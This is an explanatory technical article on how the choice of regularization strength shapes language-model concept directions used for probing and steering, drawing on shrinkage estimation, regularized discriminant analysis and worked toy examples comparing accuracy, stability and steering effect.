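# Choosing regularization for concept directions when accuracy and stability conflict

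## What is a concept direction, and what do reading and steering each ask of it?

A concept direction is a direction in a language model's internal vector space that represents a property of text, such as whether a statement is true or a review is favourable. Researchers estimate these directions from labelled examples and use them for reading, which detects whether the property is present in the text the model is processing, and for steering, which makes the model's output show more or less of the property. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes using the same vector for both, by projecting onto it to classify and by adding or subtracting it to steer. Estimating a direction requires choosing an amount of regularization, and researchers often choose it by checking how well the direction classifies. It is much less clear whether this is a sensible way to choose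 a direction meant for steering.

### Hidden states and labelled examples

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which revises it using the other tokens. A layer's output for a token is the token's hidden state at that layer, written h. The length of the list, written d, is normally the same at every layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) uses Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and d = 4,096, so each hidden state is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The model converts the hidden state from the last layer into probabilities for the next token.

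Work on concept directions assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, which is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form of the hypothesis applies to nearly all concepts, while the weak form applies only to some, and only approximately. Braun reviews the evidence and judges the strong form almost certainly false for current models, but finds a good deal of support for the weak form. Work on concept directions requires only that the weak form hold for the concept being studied.

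Estimating a concept direction requires hidden states with the concept and hidden states without it. One of Braun's datasets tests a preference for quick rewards. A prompt offers ten dollars now or a hundred dollars in a week, as options A and B. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one, and Braun records the hidden state at that letter. He uses 250 such prompts to estimate the direction and 500 different ones to test it. Because the two copies are identical up to the last letter, comparing them cancels out most of what varies from prompt to prompt, but not the letter itself. If the impatient answer were always B, the direction would partly represent "the answer is B". A property that differs between the two sets but isn't the concept is called a confound.

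### Reading with a probe

A probe is a linear classifier that takes hidden states as input. It has a weight vector w and gives each hidden state h the score wᵀh, which is the sum of each number in h multiplied by the matching number in w. With d = 2, w = (0.8, 0.6) and h = (1, 2), the score is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0. If the score exceeds some threshold, the probe classifies the concept as present.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the technique as a way to study what the layers of a network contribute. It has since become a practical tool. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of its Gemini model to catch misuse, in their case requests for help with cyberattacks. The attraction is cost: the model computes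 its hidden states anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing. (Their best probes are more elaborate than a single direction.)

Researchers judge a probe on held-out examples, which were not used to fit it. Held-out accuracy is the share of these examples that the probe classifies correctly, and it depends on the choice of threshold. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

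A toy dataset makes this concrete, and it will serve for the other definitions too. Suppose that d = 2 and that there are eight examples:

| | Hidden states |
|---|---|
| With the concept | (6, 5), (6, 3), (4, 3), (4, 1) |
| Without the concept | (3, 4), (3, 2), (1, 2), (1, 0) |

A probe that reads only the second number gives scores of 5, 3, 3 and 1 to the first row and 4, 2, 2 and 0 to the second. The example with the concept scores higher in eleven of the sixteen possible pairs with one example from each row, so the AUROC is 11/16, or about 0.69. A probe that reads only the first number ranks all sixteen pairs correctly.

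### Steering and removal

Additive steering replaces h with h + a·w while the model is running, where w is a concept direction of length 1 and a is the strength of the push. Later layers then process the altered state as they would any other input. With w = (0.8, 0.6) and a = 5, the earlier example (1, 2) becomes (5, 5), and its score along w rises from 2 to 7.

Steering with any unit vector, even a random one, raises the score along that vector by exactly a, so a higher score is no evidence that steering worked. The evidence has to come from the model's behaviour, and the steering effect is the change in a chosen measure of that behaviour. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave a model the opening of an enthusiastic film review and added increasingly negative multiples of a sentiment direction. The continuations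 became increasingly negative and stayed mostly coherent. Braun measures how far steering shifts the model's preference between the two answer letters.

The strength of a push depends on the length of the hidden state it is added to. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found hidden states of length about 10 in a Llama model and about 40,000 in a Gemma model, so they scale each push by the length of the hidden state h. They also measure each push's side effect, meaning how much it changes the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences. Without a check like this, a direction can look effective only because it disturbs the model more.

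One can also try to remove a concept by projection, which replaces h with h − (wᵀh)w, subtracting the part of h that lies along w. In the toy example this is (1, 2) − 2·(0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 0.8), and the new score is 0. When Tigges and colleagues removed their sentiment direction while a model classified film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. (If accuracy had been 90% where guessing gives 50%, that would leave about 60%.) This is a stronger result than a good probe score because it shows that the model relied on information along that direction rather than merely carrying it. A single projection doesn't necessarily delete a concept, however. According to *Null It Out* (2020), new classifiers can often still recover a property after one classifier's direction is removed, since several directions may each carry part of it. The paper's method therefore repeats the projection.

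### Mean difference, covariance and cosine

The simplest estimate of a concept direction is the mean difference, Δμ, which is the average hidden state with the concept minus the average without it. In the toy data the averages are (5, 3) and (2, 2), so Δμ = (3, 1). Contrastive activation addition, a widely used steering method, multiplies this vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the hidden state. Other methods add the weight vector of a trained probe instead. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares steering vectors of both kinds, estimated from only 50 positive and 50 negative texts.

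Δμ takes no account of how widely the examples scatter around their averages. The within-class covariance, Σ_W, records that. To compute it, subtract from each example the average of its own class. In the toy data both classes leave the same four deviations: (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). The average square of the first number is 1, the average square of the second is 2, and the average product of the two is 1. (Statisticians usually divide by slightly less than the number of examples, which changes the scale and nothing else.) Written as a matrix:

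Σ_W = [1 1; 1 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The entries on the diagonal are variances. The others show which numbers tend to rise and fall together.

The cosine measures how similar two vectors' directions are, regardless of their lengths. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If the old sample gave a mean difference of (3, 1) and a fresh sample of eight examples gave (1, 3), the cosine between the two estimates would be 6/10 = 0.6.

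That figure is unimpressive in two dimensions but would be striking in 4,096, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Even directions with a very high cosine can differ in ways that matter. In the first layer of a small GPT-2 model, Tigges and colleagues found a cosine of 0.99 between the mean difference for sentiment and the weights of a trained probe. They then collected the tokens with the most extreme scores along each direction and had GPT-4 label them. The labels agreed with the mean difference 80% of the time and with the probe 89% of the time. The researchers only briefly checked GPT-4's labels, so the exact gap deserves little weight.

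### Why some regularization is unavoidable

Braun's 250 prompts give 500 hidden states, each with 4,096 numbers, so Σ_W has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With two classes, 500 states can deviate from their class averages in at most 498 independent directions. In the remaining directions, of which there are at least 3,598, the estimated variance is exactly zero. The model's states surely vary in those directions too, but the sample is too small to show it.

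This matters because the standard way to correct Δμ for scatter is to multiply it by the inverse of Σ_W, which gives the discriminant direction, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. Inverting Σ_W amounts to dividing by the variances, which is impossible when the variance in some direction is zero. The same failure occurs in the toy data if we keep only (6, 5), (4, 1), (3, 4) and (1, 0). Every deviation is then (1, 2) or its opposite, so the matrix becomes [1 2; 2 4], which has no inverse.

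Trained probes have a related problem. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can, barring coincidences, separate the examples perfectly under any labelling, even a random one. A perfect score on the training examples then carries no information about the concept. The data also don't determine a single set of weights. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *RAPTOR* for logistic regression, the usual way of training a probe. Its loss for an example on the correct side of the boundary shrinks as the weights grow. An example with a margin of 1 contributes 0.31, and doubling all the weights reduces that to 0.13. Once every example is on the correct side, doubling the weights always lowers the total loss, so it approaches zero but never reaches a minimum.

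Regularization is any change to an estimation procedure that stops it from following the sample too closely. For logistic regression, the common choice is to add a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², which grows with the length of the weight vector and so stops the doubling. For the covariance, one adds λ to each diagonal entry. With λ = 1, the singular toy matrix becomes [2 2; 2 5], which has an inverse. The researcher has to choose λ, the penalty strength. Using the plain mean difference Δμ is also a choice of λ, equivalent to a very heavy penalty, because (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix, turns toward Δμ as λ grows.

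### Three demands on one vector

The most familiar goal in choosing λ is a direction that classifies new examples correctly. Held-out accuracy and AUROC measure this directly.

A concept direction should also come out much the same when it is estimated again from other examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study directions that separate examples of a concept from randomly drawn ones. Such directions are often used to compute the share of a class's examples for which a small step along the direction would favour that class, where 0.5 means no consistent influence. They point out that one random draw can yield 0.7 and the next 0.5, which would lead a user to opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters. They prove that the variance of the direction falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples,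 so halving the typical error takes four times as many random examples. Gao and colleagues test sampling stability by discarding a random fifth of the data twenty times, estimating the direction each time, and averaging the cosines between the resulting directions. High stability alone is not worth much, because a procedure that ignored the data and always returned the same vector would score 1.

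A direction meant for control should change behaviour as intended, and little else, when the model is pushed along it. Good classification does not guarantee this. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the mean difference with a trained probe on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 144 training examples per concept. As detectors the two were statistically indistinguishable, with average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940, so detection alone gave almost no basis for choosing between them. For steering, a language model graded the output from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and failure on any of these sharply lowered the overall score. The mean difference scored 0.239, more than twice the probe's 0.098, even with the best push strength chosen separately for each method and concept. Both scores are poor compared with the 0.894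 achieved by simply prompting the model.

Yet researchers usually choose the penalty for detection. Gao and colleagues want a direction for steering, and they say a good one should be accurate, stable and require little computation. But they select the λ with the highest accuracy on validation examples, without considering stability or steering effect. The λ that is best for accuracy need not be best for either. Sadeghi and Becker varied λ and measured both detection and steering, and found that the best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the three models they tested.

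## How does shrinkage trade bias for variance in an estimated direction?

The variance of an estimate measures how much it changes from sample to sample, and its bias is the difference between its average over all samples and the true value. The mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias, so a procedure that adds some bias still reduces the error if it lowers the variance by more than it raises the squared bias. Shrinkage makes this trade by pulling a noisy estimate toward a fixed guess, and the penalty strength λ sets how strongly it pulls.

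### Stein's result

Suppose that X is a vector of p numbers, each equal to its own unknown mean plus normally distributed noise of variance 1. The obvious estimate of the means is X itself, which has no bias and an expected squared error, summed over the p numbers, of p. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved that when p is at least 3, a single estimator has a lower expected squared error than X whatever the true means are.

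Shrinkage helps because noise makes a vector too long. If the true vector has p dimensions and squared length L, and the noise in each coordinate has variance 1, the noisy estimate X has an expected squared length of L + p. In high dimensions, its actual squared length is nearly always close to that. If p and L are both 4,000, the squared length of X is about 8,000, so we can tell from X that it is too long. Stein's approximate rule multiplies X by (8,000 − 4,000)/8,000, or one half. This reduces the variance from 4,000 to 1,000 and raises the squared bias from 0 to 1,000, so the total error halves.

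*Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (James and Stein, 1961) gives an explicit formula, which multiplies X by 1 − (p − 2)/‖X‖². When the true means are all zero, the expected error is 2 instead of p. The error rises toward p as the true means move away from zero, but never exceeds p. One can also shrink toward any other point chosen in advance, but the gain is large only if the true means lie fairly near that point.

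The guarantee covers the total error, not the error in each entry. Stein considered the case where one entry accounts for all of the true length. With the figures above, that entry is about 63, and halving it gives an error of about 1,000, compared with about 1 for X alone. He suggested splitting a very large space into parts and shrinking each part by its own factor.

Shrinking the whole vector by a single factor does not change a concept direction, which has length 1 by definition. For example, halving the mean difference Δμ leaves it pointing the same way. Some methods that shrink the class averages also leave the direction unchanged. Kalina (2025), in *A Bayesian Framework for Regularized Estimation in Multivariate Models*, derives estimates that pull both averages toward a common point. If both move by the same fraction, their difference gets shorter but does not turn. To change the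 direction, a method has to shrink some components more than others, as regularizing the covariance does.

### Shrinking a covariance matrix

Multiplying an eigenvector of Σ_W by Σ_W scales it without turning it. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, which equals the variance of the examples along that direction. A d-by-d covariance matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors. The toy matrix [1 1; 1 2] has eigenvalues of about 2.62, along (0.53, 0.85), and 0.38, along (0.85, −0.53).

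The largest eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix tend to be too large and the smallest too small. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, trace this to the definition of eigenvectors as the perpendicular axes along which the sample's variances differ most. Because these axes are chosen to make the variances as extreme as possible, they reflect chance variation in the sample as well as real structure.

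Their remedy is a weighted average of the sample covariance and a matrix with no structure at all:

Σ* = (1 − γ)Σ_W + γτI

Here τ is the average eigenvalue, which is also the average variance per dimension, and γ is the weight, between 0 and 1, on the target τI, which describes a cloud of examples equally wide in every direction. α² is the squared distance from the true covariance to the target, and β² is the expected squared distance from the true covariance to Σ_W. Using the target alone gives an error of α², all of it bias, while using Σ_W alone gives an error of β², all of it variance. Ledoit and Wolf prove that the best weight is γ = β²/(α² + β²), which gives an error of α²β²/(α² + β²), lower than both α² and β². For example, if α² and β² both equal 4, the best weight is one half and the error is 2.

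In practice, α² and β² are unknown because they depend on the true covariance. Ledoit and Wolf estimate them from the sample and show that the resulting estimator is as accurate in the limit as one that uses the true values, as long as the ratio of dimensions to examples stays bounded.

Rescaling Σ* doesn't change the direction, so the formula is equivalent to adding λ = (β²/α²)τ to each diagonal entry of Σ_W. For Gaussian data, β² is close to τ²d/n, where n is the number of examples. *Optimal shrinkage covariance matrix estimation under random sampling from elliptical distributions* (Ollila and Raninen, 2018) writes α² as τ²(s − 1), where the sphericity s is the average squared eigenvalue divided by the square of the average eigenvalue. The sphericity is 1 when all the eigenvalues are equal. If s is far below d, the best λ is therefore about τ·(d/n)/(s − 1), so one should shrink less when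 the true variances are more unequal. With 4,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, λ is τ if s = 5, but only 0.1τ if s = 41.

This λ is the best one for estimating the entries of the covariance matrix, but it may not be the best for a discriminant direction. Large eigenvalues dominate the error in the entries, whereas the direction depends on the inverse of the matrix and therefore on the small eigenvalues. In *Quadratic Shrinkage for Large Covariance Matrices*, Ledoit and Wolf later proposed an estimator that keeps the sample's eigenvectors and shrinks the inverse eigenvalues instead. Neither formula accounts for the direction of Δμ or the effects of steering along the result.

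### What λ does to a direction

The regularized family consists of the directions (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1. Write v_k for the eigenvectors of Σ_W, each of length 1, and e_k for their eigenvalues. Multiplying v_k by Σ_W + λI gives (e_k + λ)v_k, so multiplying it by the inverse divides it by e_k + λ. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular and fill the space, Δμ is the sum of its components along them, (v_kᵀΔμ)v_k. Dividing each component by its own factor gives, before scaling,

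w_λ = Σ_k (v_kᵀΔμ)/(e_k + λ) · v_k

In the toy data, Δμ = (3, 1) has a component of 2.43 along the high-variance eigenvector and 2.03 along the low-variance one. With λ = 0 these become 2.43/2.62 = 0.93 and 2.03/0.38 = 5.3, and adding the two pieces gives (5, −2). With λ = 1 the result is (1.6, −0.2), and with λ = 10 it is about (0.27, 0.06). As λ grows further, all the divisors become nearly equal and the direction approaches that of (3, 1). (Ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on squared weights, produces the same family for two classes. It uses the total covariance instead of Σ_W, but the extra term only rescales the answer. *Regularized Discriminant Analysis, Ridge Regression and Beyond* derives a more general version of this relationship.)

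Small eigenvalues cause the large errors because the formula divides by each eigenvalue. Suppose the true variance along some eigenvector is 1. If the sample overestimates it as 2, the component along that eigenvector is half as large as it should be, which is a limited error. If the sample underestimates it as 0.05, the component is twenty times as large as it should be, and any noise in Δμ along that eigenvector is magnified by the same factor.

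How bad this gets depends on d/n. If the true covariance is the identity matrix, every true eigenvalue is 1 and the correct procedure leaves Δμ unchanged. But for large samples, the sample eigenvalues spread over the interval from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², a classical result quoted in *Stable Estimation of a Covariance Matrix Guided by Nuclear Norm Penalties* (Chi and Lange, 2013). The last two columns below follow from this result and give the ratio between the largest and smallest factors that the inverse applies, which should be 1.

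| d/n | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Ratio with λ = 0 | Ratio with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.468 | 1.732 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 2.914 | 34 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 3.797 | 1,442 | 4.8 |

With two examples per dimension, plain inversion therefore weights some directions 34 times as heavily as others because of sampling noise alone. With ten examples per dimension, or about 41,000 examples for a model with d = 4,096, the ratio is still 3.7.

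If Δμ is known exactly and only the covariance is estimated from a sample, then without shrinkage the cosine between the discriminant direction and the correct one is √(1 − d/n) for large d. At d/n = 0.5, this cosine is 0.71, and shrinkage with λ = 1 raises it to 0.95.

In this example shrinkage has no cost, because the target happens to be the truth. Now suppose that the true variances along two directions are 0.1 and 10. The discriminant direction should weight the first 100 times as heavily as the second. With λ = 1 and perfect knowledge of the covariance, the ratio is only 11/1.1 = 10. The same λ that removes most of a spurious 34:1 also removes most of a genuine 100:1, and nothing in the formula distinguishes the two. This second effect is bias, and it remains however many examples one collects. (Whether the discriminant direction is the right target for steering in the first place is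 a separate matter.)

### Friedman's two parameters

*Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (Friedman, 1988; final version 1989) set out the method behind this family. Friedman started from the choice between quadratic discriminant analysis, which estimates a separate covariance for each class and gives a curved boundary, and linear discriminant analysis, which pools the classes into one covariance and gives a flat boundary. Pooling is already a form of regularization because it leaves fewer parameters to estimate, and it can help even when the classes have different covariances.

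Friedman made the choice between separate and pooled covariances continuous and added a second parameter. His first parameter moves each class's covariance toward the pooled one, with 0 giving the quadratic classifier and 1 the linear one. His second, γ, moves the result toward its average eigenvalue times the identity matrix, as in the formula above. (Friedman calls the first parameter λ, but the λ used here corresponds to his γ.) With both parameters at 1, the classifier assigns each example to the class with the nearest average, which for two classes means reading along Δμ. A single concept direction requires a flat boundary, so the regularized family keeps the first parameter at 1 and varies only γ. Sadeghi and Becker give the conversion γ = λ/(λ + τ). At λ = τ the sample and the target have equal weight, and at λ = 10τ the target has 91% of the weight.

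Friedman tested the method on simulated data with three classes and a total of 40 training examples, repeating each experiment 100 times. He chose both parameters by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data to estimate the error. In three of his settings, every class has the same covariance. One of these has equal variances in all directions. In the other two, the largest variance is 100 times the smallest, and the class averages differ mainly along low-variance directions in one and mainly along high-variance directions in the other. The table gives the share of test examples that each method misclassified. Guessing would misclassify about 0.67.

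| Setting | Method | d = 10 | d = 20 | d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variances | Linear | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| | Regularized | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Averages differ where variance is low | Linear | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| | Regularized | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Averages differ where variance is high | Linear | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| | Regularized | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Shrinkage has the most difficulty in the middle setting, because it downweights the low-variance directions, which carry nearly all the information there. Regularization does slightly worse than no regularization in that setting until d reaches 40, when the unregularized direction is close to random and the biased one is much better. Cross-validation mostly chose sensible values of γ, averaging 0.07 in the middle setting and 0.66 in the last at d = 10. In the last setting, the shrunken covariance is a very poor estimate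 of the true one, but this hardly matters because the errors are mostly in directions along which the class averages don't differ. So how much shrinkage helps depends on where Δμ points relative to the covariance, as well as on d and n.

Friedman also found that cross-validation could choose a reasonable penalty on average, but gave almost no indication of whether a particular training sample had produced a good or a bad classifier. In his six simulated settings, the correlation across the 100 repetitions between the chosen classifier's cross-validated error and its error on fresh test data ranged from −0.20 to 0.35. This ought to worry anyone who picks λ by held-out performance on one dataset, although his samples were tiny by current standards, so the exact correlations may not carry over.

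### Fewer examples than dimensions

When n is smaller than d, as is usual with hidden states, some sample eigenvalues are exactly zero. Sadeghi and Becker show that, in this case, the direction of w_λ at very small λ approximates the part of Δμ that is perpendicular to every within-class deviation in the sample, rather than the discriminant direction. This happens because the formula for w_λ divides each component by e_k + λ. As λ shrinks, components with positive eigenvalues stay finite, while those with zero eigenvalues are divided by λ alone and grow without limit. Once w_λ is scaled to length 1, only the zero-eigenvalue components remain in the limit.

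In the reduced toy data, (6, 5) and (4, 1) have the concept and (3, 4) and (1, 0) do not. Here Δμ = (3, 1) splits into (1, 2), which lies along the deviations, and (2, −1), which is perpendicular to them. The limit is therefore the direction of (2, −1). Along it, both examples with the concept score exactly 7 and both without it score exactly 2, so the classes appear to have no spread. But the four toy examples left out of this sample score 9, 5, 4 and 0, which shows that the classes do have spread in this direction and that the procedure selected a direction where the sample had none.

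The same thing happens on a larger scale with Braun's data. As λ approaches zero, the direction comes to lie almost entirely in the thousands of dimensions in which the sample has no within-class variation. It becomes the mean difference without its component in the other dimensions, and that component may well have contained most of the concept.

Other ways of handling the zero eigenvalues give different directions. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, use the pseudo-inverse, which divides by the positive eigenvalues and drops every component whose eigenvalue is zero. In the reduced toy data this gives the direction of (1, 2), which is perpendicular to the limit of w_λ. The two directions are perpendicular whenever both exist, because the limit keeps only the components that the pseudo-inverse drops. So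 if someone reports using "linear discriminant analysis without regularization" on fewer examples than dimensions, readers can't tell which direction was computed unless the person also says how the software treated the zeros.

Bickel and Levina prove that as d/n goes to infinity, the worst-case error of the pseudo-inverse version approaches one half, the same as guessing between two equally common classes. Their theorem does not directly cover the small-λ limit of w_λ, because that limit is a different direction.

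### The mean difference is noisy too

The mean difference needs no covariance estimate, but it is still estimated from data, and in thousands of dimensions its errors add up. Suppose that d = 4,000, that within each class the coordinates are independent with variance 1, and that the true mean difference has a squared length of 16. With 500 examples per class, each class average has a variance of 1/500 in each coordinate, so their difference has a variance of 2/500 = 0.004. Over 4,000 coordinates, the error has an expected squared length of 4,000 × 0.004 = 16, equal to that of the true mean difference.

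In high dimensions the noise is almost perpendicular to the signal, so their squared lengths add, and the estimate has a squared length of about 16 + 16 = 32. Its cosine with the true direction is about 4/√32 = 0.71. Two estimates from separate samples share the signal but not the noise, so the cosine between them is about 16/32 = 0.5. With 50 examples per class, the cosine with the true direction falls to 0.30 and the cosine between estimates falls to 0.09. With 5,000, they rise to 0.95 and 0.91.

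The problem barely lowers a detection score. If the classes are Gaussian, the true direction in this example has an AUROC of 0.998, and the estimate from 500 examples per class has an AUROC of 0.977. A researcher who saw only the 0.977 would probably be satisfied, although another sample of the same size would give a direction 60 degrees from the first estimate.

Errors in the estimated covariance add to this. With the same d and true difference but a larger sample of 4,000 examples per class, d/n = 0.5. When all true variances are equal, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is the product of two cosines, one for the noise in Δμ and one for the distortion from inverting the estimated covariance. The cosine between directions estimated from two independent samples is the square of that product.

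| Direction | Cosine with the truth | Cosine between two samples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.970 |
| λ = 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.994 |
| Mean difference | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.996 |

The AUROC varies by less than 0.03 over the whole family, while sampling stability doubles. The mean difference does best in all three columns here, but only because the true covariance is the identity.

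When variances are unequal, a heavier penalty can make a direction less stable, so stability can peak at an intermediate λ. The noise in Δμ is largest in the directions where the examples vary most, and the mean difference does not suppress it. In the earlier example with 500 examples per class, if 100 of the 4,000 directions have a variance of 400 but play no part in the concept, they add 160 to the squared length of the noise and lower the cosine between the mean difference and the true direction from 0.71 to 0.29. Dividing by e_k + λ with λ = 1 shrinks these components 400-fold and halves the rest, which brings the cosine back to 0.71. This assumes that the covariance is known, but large variances are easier to estimate, so some of the benefit should survive in practice.

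If the examples are independent, the squared length of the noise in Δμ is d·τ·(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of examples in the two classes. One can compute this before steering and compare it with the squared length of Δμ. Examples in matched pairs, such as Braun's, are not independent, and their noise is smaller than the formula gives.

### The choice of target

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the hidden states. Sadeghi and Becker found τ to be about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. Setting λ = 1 would therefore be a heavy penalty of 100τ in the Llama model and practically no penalty in the Gemma model, so they report λ in multiples of τ.

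Many researchers standardize their data before fitting a probe, dividing each coordinate h_j by its standard deviation s_j. Friedman points out that this changes the regularization, because shrinking the covariance of the standardized data toward the identity matrix is the same as shrinking the original covariance toward a diagonal matrix of variances. The directions estimated with and without standardization agree at λ = 0 if Σ_W has an inverse, but they diverge as λ grows.

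Under a very heavy penalty, the weights fitted to standardized data approach the mean difference of that data, which in coordinate j is Δμ_j/s_j. The probe multiplies this weight by h_j/s_j, so its weight on the original hidden state is Δμ_j/s_j². On raw data, the same penalty would give Δμ_j. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) draws the same distinction between the plain mean difference and the usual independence rule, which divides each coordinate of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance. The independence rule, also called naive Bayes or diagonal discriminant analysis, corrects for how widely each coordinate varies but treats the correlations between coordinates as zero.

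The two limits can be very different directions. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and a mean difference of 10, while the others each have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean difference of 0.5. The first coordinate counts 20 times as much as any other in the raw mean difference, but only 1/500 as much in the independence rule. Two researchers could both report using a heavy ridge penalty on the same data and get nearly unrelated vectors. A heavily penalized logistic probe depends on scaling in the same way.

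The choice of standard deviation to divide by also matters. People commonly use the standard deviation of all examples, which includes the gap between the classes and so penalizes the coordinates where the classes differ. Friedman thought the within-class standard deviation might be more natural. In the toy data, the raw mean difference weights the two coordinates 3:1. Dividing by the within-class variances makes this 6:1, and dividing by the total variances makes it about 2:1.

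Standardizing also complicates steering, because a push of size u on a standardized coordinate is a push of size s_j·u on the original one. Converting the heavily penalized weights Δμ_j/s_j back as a push gives s_j·Δμ_j/s_j = Δμ_j, the ordinary mean difference. Converting them back as probe weights gives Δμ_j/s_j². Both conversions are correct for their own purpose, so a researcher who standardizes has to choose one based on whether the direction is for steering or probing.

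The independence rule has theoretical support despite its crude assumption. Bickel and Levina show that its worst-case error stays bounded even when d is far larger than n, provided that the logarithm of d is small compared with n. The bound depends on K, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the true correlation matrix. If the best possible classifier has an error of 5%, the bound is 17% for K = 10 and 28% for K = 30. On leukaemia data for which they estimated K at roughly 30, the independence rule still did much better than the full discriminant.

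However, the proof assumes that the true class averages are concentrated in a way that lets the estimator shrink most of their coordinates almost to zero, each by its own factor. Unlike the single factor of James and Stein, these separate factors change the direction, and they remove most of the noise in Δμ. There is no guarantee that the class averages of hidden states are concentrated in this way. Fan and Fan show that when a classifier uses every coordinate without shrinkage, noise in the estimated averages can accumulate until even the independence rule does no better than guessing. They show the same for almost all linear discriminants.

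## Why can the best separating direction point away from the concept, even with unlimited data?

With enough examples, the sampling errors in Δμ and Σ_W described so far would disappear, and the discriminant direction Σ_W⁻¹Δμ would converge. But its limit is usually not Δμ, the direction in which the two classes differ. The direction that best separates the classes has to put weight on everything that varies together with the concept's coordinates, including things that have nothing to do with the concept.

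### An example with correlated noise

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and both classes are Gaussian, with means that differ by Δμ = (2, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so Σ_W = [1 0.9; 0.9 1]. These are the true values, so there is no sampling error. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so a probe that read only this coordinate would have an AUROC of 0.5.

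The second coordinate is still useful because it predicts most of the noise in the first. When the second coordinate is 1 above its mean, the first is on average 0.9 above its class mean. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first removes this predictable noise and reduces the variance from 1 to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The gap between the class means is still 2, because the second coordinate has the same mean in both classes. Measured in standard deviations, the gap grows from 2 to 4.6.

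Multiplying Δμ by the inverse covariance does the same subtraction: Σ_W⁻¹Δμ = (2/0.19)·(1, −0.9). The best separating direction is therefore (1, −0.9), 42 degrees from Δμ. The table gives the regularized directions over the full range of λ. The average variance τ is 1 here, so λ is in units of τ.

| Direction | Vector | AUROC | Gap in standard deviations | Cosine with Δμ | Cosine with (1, −0.9) |
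|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant (λ = 0) | (1, −0.9) | 0.999 | 4.6 | 0.74 | 1 |
| λ = 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.988 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| λ = 10 | (1, −0.08) | 0.936 | 2.2 | 0.997 | 0.80 |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0.921 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.74 |

The tilt disappears only if Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ_W, which in this example means that Δμ lies along (1, 1) or (1, −1). In thousands of dimensions with unequal variances, an exact match would be a coincidence.

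### Why AUROC hardly registers the rotation

Raising λ from 0 to 1 rotates the direction by 18 degrees and lowers the AUROC by 0.011. Raising it from 1 to 10 rotates the direction by 20 degrees and lowers the AUROC by 0.052, almost five times as much. But the separation measured in standard deviations falls more in the first step (1.4) than in the second (1.0).

The discrepancy comes from the formula for AUROC. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, AUROC is Φ(g/√2), where g is the gap in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Φ is nearly flat when its argument is large, so once almost every pair of examples is in the right order, further separation barely raises AUROC. If the mean difference in the example were twice as long, the full rotation of 42 degrees would lower AUROC by only 0.002.

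The same compression affects real probes. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes from one language model to another, the probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes, but only 65–79% of the gap when AUROC was converted back to gaps. AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99 are therefore very weak evidence about whether two directions point the same way. Researchers can also report the gap g without further measurements, since g = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC) if the scores are Gaussian.

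### Filters and patterns

Brain imaging researchers ran into this problem earlier, because they often trained classifiers on recordings and then read the weights as a map of where the brain was active. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the mistake by distinguishing filter vectors from pattern vectors. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the data. A pattern describes how strongly, and with which sign, the signal appears in each measurement.

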